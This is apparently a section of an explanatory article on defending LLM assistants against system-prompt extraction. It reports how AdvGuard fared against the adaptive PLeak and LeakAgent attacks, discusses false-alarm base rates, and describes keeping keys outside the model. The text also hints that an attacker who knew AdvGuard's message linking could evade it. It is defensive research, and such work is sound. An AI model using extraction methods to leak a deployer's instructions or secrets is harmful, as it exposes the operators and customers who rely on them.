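Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four small open models against PLeak and LeakAgent, two attacks that adjust to earlier replies. LeakAgent learns by trial and error. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1%, and the complete prompt appeared somewhere in the recovered text in 1% to 9%. With PromptKeeper, the complete prompt appeared slightly less often in seven of the eight combinations of attack and model, but AdvGuard needs to see only the user's messages. Neither attack was designed to evade AdvGuard, so an attacker who knew how it links messages might recover more.

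Tests also need a realistic proportion of ordinary messages. In AdvGuard's tests, one message in ten was an attack. If it caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, about 77% of the messages it flagged would be real attacks. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, that share would fall to about 3%, and the rest would come from ordinary customers. Because AdvGuard can block the rest of a session, testers should count interrupted customers as well as flagged messages.

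### Keeping secrets and access rights outside the model

The shop can protect its access key more reliably by storing it in the order system, because no message can make the model repeat text it never received. The assistant would send order lookups to that system, which would check the customer's identity and use the key itself. The retrieval software could likewise check that a user is on staff before fetching the note on crash damage.

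In Shen and colleagues' download test, no GPT with Code Interpreter turned off released a file. Turning it off protected the files far more consistently than the three defensive texts did, but it also meant losing the tool. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that systems that use encryption to separate users' retrieval results have a similar drawback, because they can prevent the model from drawing on the whole document store.

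Access controls also can't hide instructions or facts that the model needs to answer the current user. Another part of the system can enforce the voucher limit, but the model still needs instructions on its role, its tone and which subjects to discuss.

Removing sensitive information from a system prompt may not lower its leakage score. If the shop deletes the key from its system prompt, the assistant might still recite everything that remains and score 1.00 on Rouge-L recall, as before. Some developers in Yang and colleagues' survey removed personal details from their prompts after hearing of the leak, but a repeat of the survey could still count their applications as leaking.
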